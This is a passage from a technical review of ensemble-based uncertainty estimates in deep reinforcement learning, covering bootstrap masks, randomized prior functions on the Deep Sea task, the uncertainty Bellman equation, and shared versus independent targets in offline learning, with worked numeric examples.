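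The rewards in both tasks are deterministic, so the masks cannot have measured noise. They more likely prolonged the short-lived novelty signal also seen with a single fixed-reward action, where a head disagrees with the others until it receives its first data.

Miłoś and colleagues also tried redrawing the masks each time they sampled a transition from the replay buffer. This suited a different task, in which an agent with only three networks solved many randomly generated Sokoban (box-pushing) puzzles. Redrawn masks split each batch between the networks, but over time every network sees nearly every transition. The masks add randomness to training without giving the networks different data sets, so the formula for a fixed subset fraction doesn't apply.

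### The curse of diversity

Lin and colleagues found that masks had the opposite effect on Bootstrapped DQN, with scores dropping at p = 0.75 in the games they tested. Here p is almost certainly the share of transitions that each head keeps. A figure caption defines it as the chance that a head misses a transition, but their usual setting of p = 1 would then leave the heads without data. Lin and colleagues list several possible causes for the drop, including less data per head, smaller effective batches and more diversity, but say they cannot tell which is responsible.

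Their main experiments show that more diversity can hurt performance. They trained ensembles of ten separate networks, without masks, on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames with five random seeds. They scored each ensemble both with a single random head and with a majority vote of all ten. In most games, a single head did worse than an ordinary Double DQN agent that had seen the same number of frames. The same happened in three of four simulated robot tasks. Voting often made up the loss.

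To find the cause, they trained two Double DQN agents on the same batches from the same buffer. The "active" agent played 90 percent of the episodes and the "passive" one played 10 percent, which is equivalent to an ensemble of ten with nine identical members. The passive agent still scored far below the active one. The gap was about as large as the one between Double DQN and a single head of Bootstrapped DQN, and the two gaps were correlated across games.

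This is probably because an agent learns best from the consequences of its own choices. If it overrates an action, it takes that action and the result corrects the error. A head that controls only one episode in ten gets this correction less often, and the other heads may rarely take the actions it favours. Lin and colleagues call the resulting drop in performance the curse of diversity.

The active and passive agents in this experiment share a buffer, so n(s,a) is the same for both at every state and action, yet the passive agent plays much worse. The accuracy of a head's values must therefore depend on who collected the data as well as how much there is. An ensemble spread that depended only on the visit count would miss this part of the error.

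Drawing at least half of each head's training data from its own episodes did not help, and neither did switching heads at every step. A larger replay buffer helped in some robot tasks but left most of the gap in the Atari games. Using fewer heads or sharing more layers narrowed the gap, but also made the votes less diverse and reduced the gain from voting.

The remedy that worked best was to train each network to predict the value functions of the other nine as well as its own. This gives the networks a shared learning task without merging them, and it adds at most 5 percent to the number of weights. On a simulated humanoid task, it reduced the gap between one head and a single agent from about 3,000 points to 500. It also gave the best scores with voting on both the Atari games and the robots.

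Osband and colleagues evaluated their 2016 agent by majority vote, and Lin and colleagues found that in most games where the vote beat Double DQN, a single head was significantly worse than Double DQN. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging out errors rather than from better exploration. The ensemble may still explore better, though. A single head outperformed the passive agent, which suggests that data from ten different heads cover the game more usefully than data from one dominant agent.

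### Why the mask results disagree

The three comparisons differ in more than their masks:

| Experiment | Heads | Networks | Targets | Effect of masks on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, Atari | 10 | Shared trunk | Separate | Little change |
| Miłoś and colleagues, toy Montezuma's Revenge | 20 | Separate | Shared | 81% of runs solved, against 44% |
| Lin and colleagues, Atari | 10 | Separate | Separate | Worse |

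One explanation that fits all three is that masks help when ensemble members are too similar and hurt when they already differ a lot. The networks in Miłoś and colleagues' agent all train towards the same target, the mean value from the ensemble's search, so the masks replace the diversity that separate targets would have provided. The heads in Lin and colleagues' agent have separate networks and separate targets, and already differ enough to harm one another's learning.

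This is only a conjecture, because none of these studies varied masks, targets and trunks in the same experiment. The tasks also differ. Finding a single reward in a maze depends on the heads continuing to disagree about unexplored rooms, while many Atari games reward an agent continually for playing well. A designer who wants to use the spread as an exploration bonus in a maze has more reason to use masks than one who wants high average scores.

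### What recent agents claim about the spread

Plataniotis, Akasiadis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Value of Information-Enhanced Exploration in Bootstrapped DQN*, argue that heads must disagree more in rare states than in familiar ones because their differences come from random starting weights, but they do not test this against visit counts. They also argue that the raw spread is the wrong quantity to use, since disagreement matters only if it could change which action is best.

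Their measure, the expected value of information (EVOI), counts only that kind of disagreement. For an action that the heads rank below the best one on average, EVOI is the average over the heads of how far each head's value for that action exceeds the mean value of the best action, with negative amounts set to zero. In the five-head example from cell 2 of the corridor, the mean value of going right is 1.00. Only heads 2 and 4 give going left a higher value, at 1.40 and 1.10. The EVOI of going left is therefore (0.40 + 0.10)/5 = 0.10, although the spread of its values is 0.41. The agent adds the EVOI to the values of the head it is following.

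They tested the method on six Atari games that are hard to explore, with p = 1, ten heads and three random seeds. The method's average of the best human-normalised scores was 60 percent, against 51 percent for their version of Bootstrapped DQN and 44 percent for an agent that added the spread to the mean. The votes of that last agent's heads varied most in five of the six games, so more disagreement did not bring more reward. The agent gave the spread a weight of 1, ten times the weight that Chen and colleagues used in their successful agent, which may account for some of the difference. With six games and three seeds, the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

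Plataniotis and colleagues also found that the variance of the votes in ordinary Bootstrapped DQN usually started low, rose to a peak during training, and then declined or levelled off. OB2I's bonus had the same shape, unlike a count-based bonus. Votes are an imperfect stand-in for values, since two heads with almost identical values can still vote for different actions. But the pattern suggests that these heads, like OB2I's, start out too similar for their early agreement to mean much. Plataniotis and colleagues found that a short warm-up period let the heads diversify and reduced the risk of settling early on a poor policy.

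For Deep Sea, a small exploration task, they used 20 networks and resampled the data with p = 0.5, whereas for Atari they shared all the data. They did not compare different values of p.

Masked ensembles are also used in agents trained to avoid harm. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) train five networks, called cost critics, to predict the future safety cost of an action. Each critic trains on a random 80 percent of every batch, and all five share one target. The policy update penalises actions on which the critics disagree. Hou et al. derive this penalty from a formula for pricing financial options, but it reduces to a constant times the spread of the critics' predictions.

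The masks are redrawn at every update. If training passes over the data ten times, the probability that a critic never trains on a given sample is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The five critics therefore learn from practically the same data, and the masks mainly add noise to the order and weight of the updates.

Few users of these ensembles test whether the spread can be used to detect missing data, but Hou and colleagues did. For 15 fixed policies, they retrained the critics after deleting one region of the training data. As a control, they retrained the critics on data sets of the same reduced size without the targeted deletion. They measured how well the spread identified the deleted region by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random point from the region has a larger spread than a random point outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.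 Deleting the region raised the AUC by 0.168 in one comparison and 0.099 in another. When the control was noise added to the training targets, the gains were 0.126 and 0.110.

These gains are moderate and their confidence intervals exclude zero, so the spread responds to missing data and not only to a smaller sample or noisier targets. The test compares regions with data to a region without, which is the easiest version of the ranking test. It does not show whether a pair with 100 visits has half the spread of a pair with 25, or separate the effect of the masks from that of the random starting weights.

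Hou and colleagues describe disagreement among the critics as a warning signal for training, not as a probability of error or a guarantee of safety, because critics that share a bias can agree on a wrong prediction and unstable training can make them disagree about a harmless action. Increasing the ensemble from five critics to ten brought no clear gain.

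## The Deep Sea task: random priors and uncertainty passed back from later states

Atari scores are weak evidence of whether heads disagree in the right places, because an agent can score well on most of the games without seeking out unfamiliar states. In Deep Sea, the grid on which Miłoś and colleagues tried their masks, an agent that does not explore deliberately has almost no chance of finding the one reward.

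### One rewarding path

Deep Sea is an N × N grid. The agent starts in the top-left cell, and at every step it moves down one row and either left or right one column, depending on which of its two actions it takes. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each move to the left gives 0. The only positive reward, 1, is in the bottom-right corner, and the agent gets it only by moving right in every row. This path earns 0.99 in total, while every other path earns zero or less.

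The agent chooses between two actions at each of an episode's N steps, so there are 2ᴺ possible action sequences. An agent that acts at random finds the reward about once in 1,000 episodes if N = 10, and about once in 10¹⁸ if N = 60. The penalty for moving right also steers a learning agent away from the reward. Until it finds the reward, the best return it has seen is the zero it gets by staying on the left.

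The action that moves right differs from cell to cell, in a random pattern that stays fixed during training. Without this pattern, a network could solve the task by learning to repeat one action everywhere. In *A Unified Scaling Law for Bootstrapped DQNs*, Knyazhitskiy (2025) found that agents with only a few heads solved grids of N = 100 because the software had the random pattern switched off by default. With the pattern restored, the best agents solved grids up to about N = 30.

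### Heads that have only seen zeros

If we ignore the small costs, an agent that has collected a thousand episodes without finding the reward has seen only zero rewards, so every bootstrap sample also contains only zeros. If the values were stored in a table, the heads would still keep their different starting values for untried actions. In a network, the same weights produce the values of visited and unvisited states, so training on visited states also changes the values of unvisited ones.

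The extreme case is a head that is a straight line, f(x) = ax + b. If training makes it output 0 at two points, then a = b = 0 and it outputs 0 everywhere, whatever its starting weights. All such heads therefore give the same value to states the agent has never seen.

Osband and colleagues found much the same effect with neural networks, which are more flexible than lines, in their paper on randomized prior functions. They trained ensembles of small networks on eleven points evenly spaced from −1 to 1, with a target of zero at every point except x = 1. Networks that differed only in their starting weights agreed almost perfectly everywhere, including far from the data. Resampling the training points made the networks diverge to the right of the data, because some resampled sets left out the one nonzero target. The networks still agreed almost perfectly to the left, where the targets were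 all zero.

Such an ensemble fails even the ranking test, since its spread is close to zero where the visit count is zero. It also stops exploring in Deep Sea. If every head predicts roughly zero for unvisited cells and a small loss for moving right, every head values left above right, so the agent goes left whichever head it follows.

### A fixed random network in each head

Osband and colleagues repair this by adding to each head a second network that never trains:

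Qₖ(s,a) = fₖ(s,a) + β pₖ(s,a)

Here fₖ is the trainable network and pₖ is the fixed one, which they call a randomized prior function. Its weights are random and differ from head to head, and the designer sets the scale β. Training adjusts fₖ until the sum matches the targets. The table shows how this might work for three heads, in a visited cell whose target is 0 and in a cell that the agent has never visited:

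| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited cell: scaled prior | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Visited cell: trained part | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | |
| Visited cell: value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unvisited cell: scaled prior | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Unvisited cell: trained part | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | |
| Unvisited cell: value | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

In the visited cell, training on the data makes each trained part cancel its prior. In the unvisited cell, the trained parts generalise from other cells and their outputs don't cancel the priors, so the heads still disagree. Head 2 now predicts enough reward to outweigh the penalty for moving there.

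The repair works only if fitting the states in the data does not cancel the prior everywhere else. If the prior and the trained part were both straight lines, fitting two points would again cancel the prior everywhere. That is correct if the true values are linear, because two points determine a line. With deep networks, how far the cancellation spreads beyond the data depends on the architecture and the training, and Osband and colleagues rely on experiments to show that enough disagreement remains.

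Their agent is otherwise close to Bootstrapped DQN with p = 0.5. Each head's targets include its own prior at the next state, so a high estimate for a distant cell raises that head's values along the path to it. It is enough for some head to overrate the next cell whenever the agent reaches a new one. The estimate does not have to be right, and a random network that favoured the correct move in every row would be extremely rare.

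### Learning time on the grid and beyond

Osband and colleagues tested grids from N = 5 to N = 60, with 20 heads, five random seeds and up to 500,000 episodes. They counted a task as learned once the average regret per episode fell below 0.9. An agent that otherwise earns nothing meets this standard when about 9 percent of its episodes have reached the reward. They compared three agents that differed only in how they kept their heads apart:

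- The first only resampled the data.
- Another also pulled each head's weights towards their random starting values, with a penalty like the one in the linear lemma.
- The third resampled the data and added a prior function to each head.

All three agents did much better than one that explores by taking occasional random actions, but only the agent with prior functions kept learning as the grids grew. Its learning time rose roughly as N³, so doubling N from 30 to 60 multiplied it by about eight. The same doubling would multiply the learning time for random exploration by about a billion. Larger ensembles helped, but the gains levelled off early.

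The weight penalty provided little or no benefit at any strength. In a linear model, it is equivalent to an added prior function. Osband and colleagues suggest that the two differ in deep networks because a penalty acts on a very large number of weights and affects the values only indirectly, while a prior function acts on the values directly. Starting weights also affect how well a network trains, so a penalty that uses them as the prior makes them serve two purposes. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

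Two other ways of producing a spread, NoisyNet and dropout, also failed on large grids. NoisyNet learns how much noise to add to a network's weights, and dropout switches off random units. Osband and colleagues prove that the dropout spread stays the same if every data point appears twice, or a thousand times, so it cannot pass the rate test.

Cartpole swing-up tests the idea in continuous states. A pole hangs from a cart. The agent loses 0.1 reward for moving the cart and earns reward only while the pole is upright, nearly still and near the centre. Only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive reward, while the same ensemble without them, DQN and a leading algorithm for continuous control failed. With a small β, the agent settled on never moving, and with a large β, the prior's influence took longer to fade. On Montezuma's Revenge, Osband and colleagues judged the prior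 to be critical for exploration, but they used three seeds and reported the result only as curves.

### Against an agent with perfect counts

In an appendix to the same paper, Osband and colleagues gave a DQN agent a bonus of β/√n(s), where n(s) was the true number of visits to the state. They tried many values of β, and the agent always did much worse on Deep Sea than the ensemble with prior functions.

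If the spread were only a substitute for counts, exact counts should have done at least as well. But the test has two weaknesses. The bonus depended only on the state, so it could not distinguish a familiar action from an untried one in the same cell. The learning targets also changed as the bonuses shrank during exploration, so the result may reflect DQN's difficulty with changing targets rather than a problem with counts. Osband and colleagues attribute the gap to how bonuses add up over many steps, which the uncertainty Bellman equation below formalizes.

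### How the spread changes during training

Knyazhitskiy measured the spread in Deep Sea as the standard deviation of the heads' values, averaged over 64 fixed states. All the heads drew from the same stored transitions, which isolates the effect of the priors from that of resampling. The thesis focuses on grids of 8 to 12 rows and ensembles of three to six heads, where about half the runs found the reward. Among failed runs, the spread without priors was about a tenth of the spread with them. Priors delayed the spread's collapse but did not always prevent it.

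Across more than 40,000 configurations, the chance that K heads find the reward on a grid of N rows within 50,000 episodes roughly followed

1 − (1 − ψᴺ)ᴷ

as if each head had an independent chance ψ of getting each row right. The fitted ψ was 0.80 without priors and 0.87 with them. For ten heads and ten rows, that gives a 68 percent chance of success without priors and 94 percent with them. The formula is too optimistic for large ensembles. Beyond 32 rows, none of the 128 runs with 32 heads found the reward, although the fitted law put the chance at about 0.4. Knyazhitskiy found little gain from using more than ten heads.

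An average over 64 states shows whether the heads still disagree, but not in which states. In *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Vaart (2026) mapped the spread beside the visit counts on a 30 × 30 grid at four points between 1,000 and 75,000 steps. The agent was an ensemble of ten networks trained with a sampling method from Bayesian statistics. The spread stayed high in cells with no visits, so judging by eye, this ensemble passes the ranking test.

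Because Deep Sea's rewards are deterministic, the trained parts cancel the priors in a cell once it is in every head's data and training has converged, whether the agent has visited the cell ten times or a thousand. The priors therefore let the spread distinguish unvisited cells from visited ones, but among visited cells it should fall much faster than 1/√n. Any disagreement that remains in a well-visited cell mostly comes from the states that follow it.

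### A familiar state with an untried action ahead

Suppose an agent has visited state A 10,000 times. The only action in A leads to state B without a reward. In B the agent has always chosen the same action, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, and it has never tried the other one. Five heads with random priors might value these actions as follows, with γ = 0.9:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Spread |
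|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried action in B | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 0.75 |
| Best value in B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Action in A | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.26 | 0 | 0.51 |

The local bonus for A is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, while the spread there is 0.51. Both are correct, because the bonus measures uncertainty about what happens immediately after A, while the spread measures uncertainty about the value of A, which depends on an action the agent has not tried. Three of the five heads give that action the highest value, so the agent will probably take it soon. If it also gives a reward of 0 and all the heads train on the result, their values for it drop to 0, and later backups bring their values for A to 0 as well. The spread at A then falls from 0.51 to 0, while A's visit count rises only from 10,000 to 10,001.

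A count-based bonus in a later state B also reaches an earlier state A through TD backups. The heads' spread at each state should therefore match the propagated bonuses, and comparing it with that state's own 1/√n will make a correct ensemble look wrong.

Disagreement travels back in this example because each head uses its own value of B as its target. Osband and colleagues prove a lemma about what happens when that link is missing. Let Y be the uncertain value of B, normally distributed with mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y², and let X be the estimate for A, with mean μ and variance σ². If training draws X and Y independently and minimises the squared difference between them, the expected loss is

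E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y²

The minimum lies at μ = μ_Y and σ = 0. The estimate for A has the right mean but no uncertainty, although its true variance is σ_Y² (ignoring the discount). In an ensemble, each head k fits its own Xₖ to its own Yₖ, so the difference Xₖ − Yₖ can reach zero while the heads still disagree. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma may be little more than a warning against the squared loss, but they point out that most methods that fit a probability distribution to a Q-network's weights used this loss.

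### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, give a formula for how much uncertainty should arrive from later states. For a fixed policy π, and with a discount factor, it is

u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + γ² Σ π(a′|s′) P(s′|s,a) u(s′,a′)

The sum runs over next states and actions, and P is the agent's expected transition probability. The local uncertainty ν(s,a) comes from not knowing the mean reward and the transition probabilities at (s,a) itself. The equation has the same form as the one for Q-values, with variances in place of rewards and γ² in place of γ. For the undiscounted case, O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is at least as large as the variance of the Q-value under the Bayesian posterior.

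In a table with suitable priors, ν is at most a constant C divided by n(s,a), so the visit counts reappear, but along the whole path. Suppose an agent will pass through three state-action pairs with 10,000, 100 and 4 visits, and γ is close to 1. The uncertainty at the start is about

√(C/10,000 + C/100 + C/4) ≈ 0.51√C

which is almost entirely due to the pair with four visits. In the example with A and B, a policy that always takes the untried action has u = 0.75² in B and therefore a standard deviation of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.67 in A. The five heads gave 0.51 because two of them would not take that action, whereas the equation assumes a single policy.

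The formula also explains why summed bonuses can be too large. In an example by O'Donoghue and colleagues, one action gives a single reward with variance σ², and another leads through H states whose rewards each have variance σ²/H. After n tries of each action, the true uncertainty about both is σ/√n. A bonus for the standard deviation at each state gives σ/√n for the single reward, but adds up to

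H · σ/√(Hn) = σ√(H/n)

for the chain, which is √H times too large. The agent must take the chain H times as often before the two bonuses are equal. In simulations with H = 10 and 500 seeds, an agent that used the uncertainty equation quickly found that the single reward was better, while an agent with summed bonuses had much higher regret. In a 60-row Deep Sea, the same effect could inflate a bonus by up to √60, or about 7.7, which may be part of the reason that perfect counts did so badly there.

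Variances add up like this only if the errors along the path are independent. The proof ensures this by assuming that the agent cannot return to the same state within an episode. This holds in Deep Sea, where the agent moves down a row at every step, but not in many other tasks. Suppose an action returns the agent to the same state, and its mean reward is uncertain by σ. Its value is the mean reward divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 the true uncertainty is 10σ. The equation gives √(σ²/(1 − γ²)), or about 2.3σ, because it treats the reward error as independent at each step. If each head keeps its own fixed share of the data, it repeats the same error at every step, so the spread across heads has the correct factor of 10.

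For Atari, O'Donoghue and colleagues added a second output to DQN that learns u, with the elliptical bonus on the network's last-layer features (squared) as the local uncertainty. The agent draws a random value for each action, using √u as its standard deviation, and takes the highest. They trained it on 57 games for 200 million frames with three seeds, and compared it with an agent that added the square root of the same local uncertainty to its rewards:

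| Agent | Median score (human = 100%) | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 21 |
| DQN with a bonus for local uncertainty | 77% | 24 |
| Uncertainty equation, one-step backups | 95% | 26 |
| Uncertainty equation, 150-step backups | 126% | 35 |

The 150-step version passes uncertainty back to early states much faster, and its lead suggests that this speed matters. The comparison with the bonus agent is harder to interpret because that agent also took random actions to explore. O'Donoghue and colleagues call the method a heuristic, since Atari games violate the theorem's assumptions.

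A network that learns u can be wrong outside its training data. Oren and colleagues guard against this by combining its output with a direct measure of how novel a state is. Their agent also searches ahead, adding up the discounted variances along each simulated path. On Deep Sea, it learned much faster than an otherwise identical agent that did not use the search to estimate uncertainty.

### Arbitrary priors

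A prior in Bayesian statistics should represent what someone believes before seeing data. A random network represents no belief about the task, and van der Vaart objects that randomized prior functions have no theoretical basis as priors for neural networks. Diaz-Bone and colleagues object on practical grounds that the choice of prior is critical for calibration, but agents have mostly used random networks of one standard type.

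The scale β is just as arbitrary. Suppose the fixed network has one hidden layer of 20 rectified linear units and standard initial weights, which are smaller when there are more inputs. Deep Sea has one input per cell, so the network's output has a standard deviation of about 0.12 when N = 10 and 0.02 when N = 60. With β = 10, the value Osband and colleagues chose, the heads start with a spread of about 1.2 on the small grid and 0.2 on the large one, although the reward is 1 on both. Knyazhitskiy found that performance kept improving up to β = 10, the largest value tested, but used a default of 3 in the thesis and attributes its failure to match the roughly 50 rows of the original work to such settings.

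On cartpole, van der Vaart's thesis reports that prior functions did not work with ten heads at prior scales of 5, 15 or 30. The thesis also presents an ensemble that approximates the Bayesian posterior over network weights. This ensemble learned cartpole and roughly matched the prior functions on Deep Sea. In a small regression test where the true posterior was accurately known, it also came closer to that posterior than an ensemble with prior functions did.

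This alternative also has an arbitrary prior, usually a normal distribution for each weight. Van der Vaart tested that choice on 18 tasks and found that the weights of trained networks had much heavier tails. TD errors, which are usually assumed to be normally distributed, were not on any task. Agents scored better when van der Vaart artificially narrowed the posterior, and on Deep Sea an ensemble of single best fits outperformed the posterior. The more principled derivation has therefore not yet produced a more reliable spread.

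### Does the spread settle down?

Every agent of this kind alternates between fitting its heads to the target networks and copying the heads into those networks. For ordinary Q-values in a table, repeating these steps converges to a single set of values, by a classic argument. It is less obvious that a distribution of values also converges.

*Bayesian Bellman Operators*, a 2021 paper, approaches the problem by placing the uncertainty on the backup itself instead of on the values. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) treats randomized priors as one way to approximate the resulting posterior, and its guarantees concern what happens as the data grow without limit. Van der Vaart's epistemic Bellman operator works with any fixed data set. It draws a table of Q-values from the current distribution, applies a TD backup B to the table, and adds random noise ε for the local uncertainty:

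Q_new = B(Q) + ε

Van der Vaart proves that each application brings any two starting distributions closer together by a factor of γ, if ε does not depend on Q. Repeated backups therefore lead to one final distribution, whatever the heads' starting values. If the policy is fixed and the noise averages zero, the mean of this distribution is the ordinary Q-value, and its covariance matrix Σ satisfies

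Σ = γ² T Σ Tᵀ + Σ_ε

where T holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next and Σ_ε is the covariance of the noise. This is the uncertainty Bellman equation with the correlations between actions included. The correlations matter when two actions lead to the same state. All the heads may disagree about the value of that state, but each head gives both actions the same future, so the disagreement does not affect which action is better. O'Donoghue and colleagues' Atari agent draws its random values separately for each action and loses this information.

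The theorem proves that the spread converges, but the limit can be the wrong size. Because each backup draws fresh noise, the uncertainty of an action that leads back to its own state is again 2.3σ instead of 10σ. The theorem covers only tabular value functions.

When the backup takes a maximum over actions, disagreement among the heads also raises their average value. In the example with A and B, the heads' average for the untried action is 0.3. Backing up that average would give A a value of 0.27, but the heads' average for A is 0.43. Van der Vaart measured this effect in a random problem with 30 states and five actions. The overestimate grew in proportion to the noise, and it disappeared when one draw of the Q-values was used to choose the action and an independent draw was used to evaluate it.

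## Fixed datasets: independent and shared training targets

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed dataset that someone else collected, such as a hospital's treatment records. Unlike the agents in Deep Sea, it cannot correct an overrated action by trying it.

Gaps in the data cause errors through the TD backup. The target for a transition (s, a, r, s′) contains the value of the action a′ that the new policy would take in s′, and the dataset may hold no example of that action. Its estimated value is then a guess, and the policy tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 on average. If an error of this size enters at every step and γ = 0.9, the overestimate e satisfies e = 0.9(e + 1.5), so it grows to 13.5.

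The usual remedy is pessimism, which subtracts the spread to keep the policy near well-covered actions. The result is a lower confidence bound:

Q_LCB(s,a) = Q̄(s,a) − β u(s,a)

The spread must be more reliable for pessimism than for exploration. An exploring agent that misses one unfamiliar action loses some time, but an offline agent can fail if the heads agree on too high a value for a single action.

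### When to take the standard deviation

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared two ways of training the heads. In both, every head sees all the data (p = 1), and the heads differ only in their random starting weights. With independent targets, head k uses its own value for the next action:

yₖ = r + γ Qₖ(s′,a′)

With shared pessimistic targets, every head trains towards the same number:

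y = r + γ ( Q̄(s′,a′) − u(s′,a′) )

With either independent or shared targets, the policy then maximises a lower bound computed from the trained heads. Most earlier offline methods with ensembles used a shared target, often computed from the lowest head's value instead of the mean minus the spread.

The formulas for the two penalties are exact for very wide networks, which behave like linear models. They need two ingredients. Δₖ is the deviation that head k keeps at the next actions, which is its random starting value there minus the part that fitting the data removes. The matrix C describes how training generalises: its entry in row i and column j is the change in the value of the next action in transition i when training raises the value of the action in transition j by 1. Repeated backups apply C again and again, which adds up to

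B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

If this sum converges, both methods have the same mean value before any pessimism. Their penalties for β = 1 are

independent targets: √( E[(BΔ)²] )

shared targets: B √( E[Δ²] )

where E is the average over heads. With independent targets, each head's deviation passes through the backups with its sign intact, and the standard deviation comes last. With shared targets, all heads fit the same numbers, so their only spread in any round comes from Δ. The standard deviation comes first, and B then carries it backwards as a fixed deduction.

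The square root of an average square cannot be negative, so independent targets always give a penalty. With shared targets, the penalty B can become a bonus, because C can have negative entries. These occur when raising the value of one action lowers the value of another, which can happen in a linear model or a network.

### A penalty that becomes a bonus

Two transitions are enough to show the effect. Suppose values are linear in the features, every reward is 0, γ = 0.9 and β = 1. One transition takes an action with features x and leads to a state where the policy would choose an action with features z. The other leads to a state where the policy would choose an action with features −x + 0.2v. The directions x, z and v are perpendicular and have length 1, and neither z nor v appears in the data. The heads start from standard normal weights. After training, the means and spreads are:

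| Action | Independent: mean and spread | Lower bound | Shared: mean and spread | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, never tried | 0 and 1 | −1 | 0 and 1 | −1 |
| x, in the data | 0 and 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 and 0 | −0.9 |
| −x + 0.2v, never tried | 0 and 0.92 | −0.92 | 0.9 and 0.2 | +0.70 |

With shared targets, uncertainty about z leads every head to assign x the same value, −0.9. The linear model then assigns a value of about 0.9 to an action with nearly opposite features. The agent prefers this action, which nobody has tried, although every reward in the data is 0. With independent targets, each head's estimate for x depends on its own estimate for z, so the heads disagree about the untried action by the right amount.

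To see how easily this happens, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated random datasets for linear heads. They represented each state and each action with 30 random numbers, set γ to 0.5, and gave each dataset five episodes of five steps. They ran 1,000 seeds and dropped the runs in which the backups could diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, or at least 22 percent, the shared penalty was a bonus for at least one of the next actions. The simulation shows that the flaw can occur without a contrived problem. It doesn't show how common the flaw is with realistic data, because each dataset had only 25 transitions to fit 60 weights.

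The sign error cannot occur in a table, because raising one entry never lowers another, so C has no negative entries. VIBE's shared optimistic target is safe there for the same reason. Shared targets can still be too pessimistic in a table, because they add standard deviations along a path. This overstates the uncertainty by the same factor as summing bonuses does, which is √10 for ten equal and independent deviations.

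Ghasemipour and colleagues also plotted the spread in a small task where they could tell what it should look like. The agent moves along a line from −1 to 1 and gets a reward near the right end. The dataset contained 40 episodes of 30 random steps, minus every transition that touched the middle third of the line. They then evaluated a policy that always moves 0.1 to the right. With independent targets, 64 heads agreed to the right of the gap and disagreed inside it and to its left. Both sides had similar amounts of data, but a policy that starts on the left must cross the gap to reach the reward, so its value there is uncertain.

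Shared and independent targets gave similar lower bounds in this task, so the flaw in shared targets does not appear in every problem. As the networks became wider under the scaling that the theorem assumes, the ensemble's spread shrank and lost its shape. It kept its shape under a different scaling that lets wide networks learn features. The theorem explains the difference between the targets, but the useful spread in practice seems to depend on feature learning, which the theorem leaves out.

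### Results in mazes and on walking robots

Ghasemipour and colleagues built MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), an agent with independent targets, and tested it on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. In the antmaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must reach the far corner of a maze and is rewarded only when it gets there. The data consist of runs along arbitrary paths, so the agent has to join pieces of different runs. The best earlier method in the comparison was implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates actions outside the data.

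| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 heads | MSG, 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Two versions with shared targets, one using the mean minus the spread and one using the minimum, failed completely on these mazes with both 4 and 64 heads, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran two seeds per setting for the shared versions, against five for MSG, but such complete failure is unlikely to be chance. It is less clear that the sign error caused it, because excessive pessimism along a long path would also stop an agent from reaching a distant goal, and the benchmark does not separate the two explanations.

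The difference was smaller on the locomotion tasks, in which a simulated cheetah, hopper or walker learns to run. With four heads, the shared minimum performed as well as MSG, while the shared mean minus spread did worse than a single network. With 64 heads, the shared minimum's performance fell sharply on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's did not change.

More heads helped MSG in the large mazes and made no difference on the locomotion data. Part of the benefit may come from a less noisy estimate of the spread across heads, which has a sampling error of about 41 percent with 4 heads and 9 percent with 64. Four heads worked well in many mazes, but the results were more sensitive to the other settings.

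MSG also needed more than the raw spread. The best weight β was 4 or 8, far above the 1 in the formulas, and most of the best runs added a term that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to the values of actions in the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this term necessary for narrow datasets, such as those with only expert behaviour. If the data contain no bad actions, the heads can't learn that such actions are bad, so their disagreement is a weak sign that an action is bad.

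### Heads that agree on actions outside the data

Heads can agree on an unseen action, as they did on unvisited cells in Deep Sea, because networks with the same design and training data tend to generalise in similar ways. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adds that enlarging the ensemble may not help on its own, since the extra members can settle into a few similar solutions. In offline learning the policy makes this worse, because it is trained to choose actions with a high lower bound and so selects those that the heads wrongly agree have a high value.

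Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, several of whom had also built OB2I, train directly on such actions. Their agent, PBRL, has two kinds of targets. For a transition in the data, head k trains towards

r + γ ( Qₖ(s′,a′) − β_in u(s′,a′) )

PBRL mixes independent and shared targets. Each head uses its own next-state value, but all heads subtract the same penalty. PBRL worked best with a penalty weight β_in between 0.0001 and 0.01, so in practice the targets are almost independent.

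The other kind of target needs no reward or next state. The agent takes a state from the data, draws an action from its current policy, and trains each head towards its own current value minus a penalty:

Qₖ(s,a) − β_ood u(s,a)

with a floor at 0 to keep the early stages of training stable. If the spread at this action is 0.5 and β_ood is 1, every head's target is 0.5 below its present value. If the spread is 0.01, the target is almost the same as the value, so the agent can still choose an untried action that resembles familiar ones.

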